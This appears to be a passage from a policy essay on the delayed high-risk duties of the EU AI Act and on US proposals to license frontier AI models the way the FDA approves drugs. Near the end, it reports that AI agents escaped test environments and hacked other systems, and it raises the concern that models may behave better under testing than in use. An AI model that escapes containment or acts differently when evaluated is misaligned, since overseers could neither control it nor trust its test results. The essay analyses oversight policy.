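|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
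| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would run the system. Companies would have had to comply before the standards showing them how were ready.

Delaying the high-risk duties has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin. A vendor that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also discourages updates, even those that would make the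 products more accurate or less biased. Congress took a better approach in 1962, when it ordered a review of drugs already on sale. The EU could similarly set a compliance deadline for older AI systems, starting with those that affect the most people.

### Were the tiers out of date before they applied?

By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission's first draft. General-purpose chatbots spread during the negotiations, and agents followed. The 2026 amendment lists AI types for notified bodies to use when they apply for designation, and it puts agents in a catch-all category of "other emerging AI technologies", although companies were already using agents widely by then.

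The Act's list of high-risk uses has aged better than its assumption that someone chooses a purpose for each system and assesses the system for that purpose. Ranking job applicants can harm people whether the program uses a simple formula or a language model, so a rule based on the use does not become obsolete with each new technique. The assumption has aged badly, and adding more uses to the list will not fix it.

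The Commission can update parts of the Act through delegated acts, which is much faster than passing a new law. It can add or remove high-risk uses, change the computing threshold and revise the assessment procedures. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission must also regularly review the prohibited practices and the high-risk list. But it can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot for lonely people does not obviously fit any of them, so making it high-risk would probably require legislation.

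Legislation can also be fairly quick. The ban on nude images made without consent became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed the wider amendment, and it has applied since December 2, 2026. It passed quickly partly because the harm was obvious and few people wanted to defend apps that make such images. A dispute over how to treat agents would probably take longer to settle.

Planned adaptation, as McCray and colleagues defined it, requires a systematic effort to gather evidence as well as the power to revise rules. The Act's monitoring and incident reports could supply that evidence, but for high-risk systems those duties were postponed along with the other requirements. The Commission will therefore have little evidence on whether self-assessment works when it carries out its early reviews. The Commission could start collecting some now by paying independent laboratories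 to test hiring programs already on sale and comparing the results with the vendors' own figures.

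## Proposals to approve frontier AI models as the FDA approves drugs

The EU AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without asking permission. In the United States, senators, researchers and even AI companies have proposed stricter rules for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Developers would have to test a frontier model and get a regulator's approval before releasing it, as drug companies do with new drugs. Congress has passed no such law, but the federal government held back models from two companies in 2026.

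### From an "FDA for algorithms" to licenses for models

The idea is about ten years old. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", arguing that black-box algorithms resemble complex drugs and could cause similar crises. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects this and other early versions. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell wanted the level of scrutiny to vary with the type of code, much as the FDA has more power over drugs than over dietary supplements.

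In 2023 the proposals shifted from algorithms in general to the largest models. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Models would have to pass specific tests, such as whether they could copy themselves, and outside experts would check compliance. Markus Anderljung and colleagues then proposed a license for deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly another for developing one. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a license, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting.

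None of this became law, and by July 2024 AI Now thought any American requirement for review before release was a long way off. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

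### The June order and the September accord

The order that President Trump eventually signed was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. A leaked draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony, saying the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him in the preceding day.

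Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the version that Trump signed on June 2. Federal agencies would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of those models could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order may not be read as creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

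Görgen, writing when the order was still a draft, thought the choice of the NSA was the biggest departure from the FDA model. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas an intelligence agency keeps its work secret by default.

The government soon showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration cleared a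 broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In a September letter, a coalition asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

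On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
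| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company kept its promises without showing that the promises were good enough. FDA reviewers, by contrast, apply a legal standard that the drug company did not write.

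### The bills before Congress

Two bills would go further. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program, and those that released a model without doing so would be fined $1 million a day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

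The bill is also designed for revision. The department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system within 360 days and update it every year (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress would have test results to use in that decision. Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that testing before release "is not enough" and asked lawmakers to add reporting of harm after release, which the bill lacks (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

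The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, does include such reports. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the company. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three levels:

| Developer | Finances over the past three years | Main duties |
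|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

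A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The department could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order.

A developer can release a model on the day it publishes the report, without waiting for an answer, so the bill is not approval regulation. The verifiers mainly judge the company's framework and practices, so the bill is closer to the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot than to its review of drugs. Unlike the FDA's device classes, which depend on the product, the bill's levels depend on a company's finances, so a small company with a dangerous model would have the lightest duties.

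The bill would override some state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should not pass that act as written, but would support a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat more power.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk and also allows emergency orders only when such a risk is imminent. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety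 first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker overall and says it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. After similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### What two research institutes would borrow

Two detailed studies have asked which parts of the FDA's system are worth copying, and they disagree about where to put the approval.

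*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the British Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as class III medical devices and more novel, with risks that may be just as severe. The report proposes requiring approval before a foundation model goes on the market. Developers would have to prove that the model was safe, and outside auditors would check the evidence. High-risk applications built on the model would need a second approval. Developers would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, and a regulator could order them to restrict or retire a harmful model.

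AI Now, an American institute, convened experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, because a regulator can check whether a hiring program or a medical chatbot works as intended. A foundation model has no fixed purpose, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. AI Now suggests that such models may be better regulated through compulsory documentation and rules like those in finance, which address risks to a whole system.

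Each is right about a different kind of harm. Whether a hiring program is biased depends on how an employer uses it, so testing the underlying model would reveal little about its bias. But a model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous whichever product contains it. If regulators checked only applications, they would miss a criminal who used the model directly. Requiring approval for foundation models makes the most sense for a short list of dangerous abilities like this one.

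AI Now also draws two lessons that people debating catastrophe tend to overlook. First, the FDA evaluates whether a drug works, not just whether it is safe. AI companies rarely have to prove the benefits of their products, which makes it hard to say what risks are worth taking. Second, the FDA's power over sales led companies to learn more about how their drugs worked, because they needed evidence to enter the market. AI developers might likewise learn more about their models if they needed evidence to sell them.

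Funding is another point of difference. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory industry fees so that the regulator can afford its own experts. It notes that Britain's nuclear regulator has around 700 staff and its aviation regulator more than 1,000. AI Now points out that the FDA, which already relies partly on such fees, has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them, which gives those companies leverage. Congress could avoid most of this problem by fixing an AI regulator's fees in law instead of letting the regulator negotiate them with the companies it reviews.

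### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that approval regulation needs to work. In their account, testing and the regulator's power to refuse a product strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator will refuse the product without good evidence, and the regulator can set rules for testing because the company needs its permission. They identified several features of the drug industry that make this possible and found that frontier AI mostly lacked them, though some of that has since changed.

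A drug is a fixed molecule, so a regulator can combine the results of thousands of patients. A frontier model can change after release. Another company may train it further or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and either change can create risks that the original tests did not cover. Regulators then have to decide which changes make it a new product.

The recent proposals are at least meant to address this problem. The FRONTIER Act counts computation used in later training, as well as in the original run, toward its threshold. It also requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as letting users train the model further or publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The June order defines covered models by what they can do instead of by computation. Capability is a better guide to danger, but a developer cannot be sure whether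 its model is covered until someone has tested it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Regulators know who makes new drugs because trials are expensive and a company has to name itself to get a patent or an approval. Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI developers might be just as easy to identify if training costs kept rising, but they worried about cheaper methods and the many companies that adapt other people's models.

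The leading AI developers are now easy to identify. Six companies signed the accord, though China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the Center for American Progress lists among frontier developers, did not. The FRONTIER Act can identify the biggest developers by their accounts, and it would require large developers to register every year and name their major owners. Companies that adapt models are much harder to count, and they often lack the information they need to test what they sell.

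*Measurable risks.* Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of measuring AI's risks one of the two biggest obstacles. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it, how often to expect it and what it leads to. AI could cause disasters to which nobody can assign a probability, and probably others that nobody has imagined. Testers mainly look for these by "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, such tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices and gave no warning of the crisis.

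Testing AI models for hacking ability has clearly progressed. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is the best place to begin because whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program has a fairly objective answer. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder.

A test of ability still does not settle whether to approve the model, since defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. The standard in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $10 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. If some experts put the chance at 0.1 percent and others at 10 percent, the expected loss is either $1 billion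 or $100 billion, so the model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second. A regulator would do better to set thresholds for particular abilities and require stronger safeguards for models that exceed them.

Drug testing is easier for regulators to observe than AI testing. A company must tell the FDA before it gives a new drug to people, and the trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and patients, so hiding one would be difficult. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and never disclose a bad result. Banks may be a better comparison, but their regulators have far more people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

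Outsiders now see more than they did in 2024. According to Görgen, the Commerce Department's AI testing center had nominally carried out 40 pre-release model evaluations by May 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have access to unredacted records and would report to the government at least every six months. The company would choose and pay its verifier, which invites leniency. The bill sensibly counters this by revoking a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

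It is hard to sell a new medicine in secret, partly because insurers will not pay for one they don't recognize. Training a frontier model can also be hard to hide, because it takes huge data centers and the companies that supply the computing power can often tell when it is happening. Later changes to a model need much less computation, so they are harder to notice than the first version. No general American law requires developers to report large training runs in advance, although the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed such a requirement. The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to summarize, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

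*Enforceable bans.* Enforcement was Carpenter and Ezell's other major concern. A drug company that sells an unapproved product has to get it past doctors, pharmacies and insurers, whereas an AI developer needs only a website and could operate from a country with weaker rules. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed that the American government can quickly remove a large American company's model from the market, but not that it can stop a foreign developer or a small one that is willing to break the law.

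Fines may not deter the richest companies. AI Now says technology firms already treat them as a budget item. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting rules. A developer at the bottom of the "very large" level takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 22 percent of its revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would be about 2 percent. The FDA's main threat is to keep a product off the market, which costs a company more when the product is more valuable.

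Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation itself took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure in AI by starting with lighter rules. The danger, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

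### Harm before release, and copies that nobody can recall

An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, whereas a drug that fails its trials hurts no one else. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch bill in July 2026 after the disclosure of an autonomous hack involving OpenAI models, according to an article on his office's website. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Someone could also steal an unreleased model.

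An approval requirement that begins at release comes too late for these risks. Altman and Anderljung also raised the possibility of licensing development, but a regulator has no model to test before training. The regulator could still check how well the company protects its computers, limits the model's access to the internet and monitors what the model does. The FDA does something similar when it reviews a company's plans and animal data before the first human trial. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use through assessments and reports, whereas the June order concerns access shortly before release.

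Withdrawal is the other weak point. When the FDA removes a drug, pharmacies stop selling it and the remaining pills run out or expire. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even faster, but if it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using and changing the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that websites hosting such models take down harmful ones, which would slow their spread but would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

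Early release with the option of later withdrawal can make sense for a drug, but it is a poor policy for downloadable models with dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, but it requires only a risk assessment and a public report. If Congress required prior approval for only one step, it should be the release of weights.

Carpenter and Ezell raise the concern that training might encourage advanced models to behave better in tests than in actual use. A good test result may therefore be weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, which cannot detect that it is in a trial.

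### Delay, incumbents and expertise

*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the standard case against licensing. It points out that developers update AI systems every week or even every day, so an official review could be out of date before it was finished. Developers might also move to countries that don't require a review.

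The harm from delay depends on what needs approval. If a developer finishes a major new model every three months, a 30-day review would make each model a month late, but users would still get a new one every three months. With a 90-day review, each model would come out just as the developer finished its successor. Either review would be too slow for weekly repairs, since a known security flaw would stay open for at least a month. Approval should therefore cover new models and major increases in ability, and developers should be free to make routine fixes without it.

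The threat to move abroad is less convincing, because a company would need a license to sell in the United States wherever it trained its model, and few large developers would give up American customers. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once looser than the FDA's but moved toward the American standard. Foreign models that people can download are the exception, and a purely American rule would do little about them.

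R Street also expects established companies to shape the rules in ways that raise their rivals' costs. This is a serious risk. Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and AI Now, which favors stricter regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition among drug companies. The FRONTIER Act deals with cost by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties, but a small company could then build a dangerous model without having to meet those duties. It would be safer to test every model above a given level of ability and have the government pay for small companies' tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends helping smaller companies to comply.

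Another objection is that AI has uses in every industry, so an agency that judged all of them would need expertise in policing, transport and music. R Street says such an agency would become a "shadow legislator" and would rather leave each use to the agency that already understands it. This is a good argument against one regulator for all AI, but a much weaker one against a specialized body that tests frontier models for a few catastrophic risks, because no existing agency for cars or medicines would do that job. MIRI, a research institute that works on preventing AI from causing human extinction, supports the Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly because it would help the government understand a rapidly changing technology (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025).

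Voluntary testing is the usual alternative, and it lets companies help improve the tests without a legal fight. But, as Just Security objects, it cannot bind developers who decline to take part or who later withdraw, and those are the developers a safety rule most needs to reach.

### Political misuse, and approval without published standards

Opponents of licensing worry most about giving politicians power over a technology that produces speech. The Cato Institute warns that a regulator could punish companies the president dislikes. In 2023, R Street raised a similar concern about official audits. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that supports regulating frontier AI, worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of releasing it. It also worries that an administration could give one political party early access to a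 model before an election, or delay a company that competes with the president's friends.

These are mostly warnings about what might happen. But when the administration restricted Anthropic's models, it had already been in a legal fight with the company for months, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was about safety or retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

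Cato draws the broader conclusion that the voluntary system is already "a licensing system in disguise". The government evaluated models, kept them from the public and then let them return. There is no published standard for what made them too dangerous in June or safe enough later. Companies have also seen what can happen to a developer that the government wants to stop, so they have good reason to agree to its requests. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, independently reached nearly the same view.

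The description only half fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The government clearly used a power to refuse, but it is doubtful that it based its decision about Anthropic on required tests. According to Cato, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe, and the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence instead of a report by experts.

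The missing half produces most of the benefit. A drug company invests in good trials because it knows that good trials win approval. An AI developer cannot design its research to meet a standard it does not know. It may reasonably decide that a friendly relationship with the White House will help it more than another month of safety tests. The public then waits longer for new models without getting the evidence that an approval system should produce.

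Cato considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and does not want it for AI. But it considers the informal system worse in some ways, because the FDA has to follow an established process, decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Having no formal approval system would therefore not necessarily prevent political misuse, since a president could still use export controls or other powers that were not designed for approving AI models.

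If the government published its hacking tests in full, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals could learn which weaknesses to look for. But it can keep the test questions secret and still publish the abilities it tests for, the level that triggers a restriction and the reasons for each decision, as examiners routinely do.

Both think tanks want Congress to write the rules. Cato asks for a law limited to significant risks, with public reasons for each restriction and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. A temporary power is a good compromise because an emergency may not leave time for a full review. It should expire automatically, perhaps after 30 days, unless the government has by then published its reasons and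 shown a court the supporting test results.
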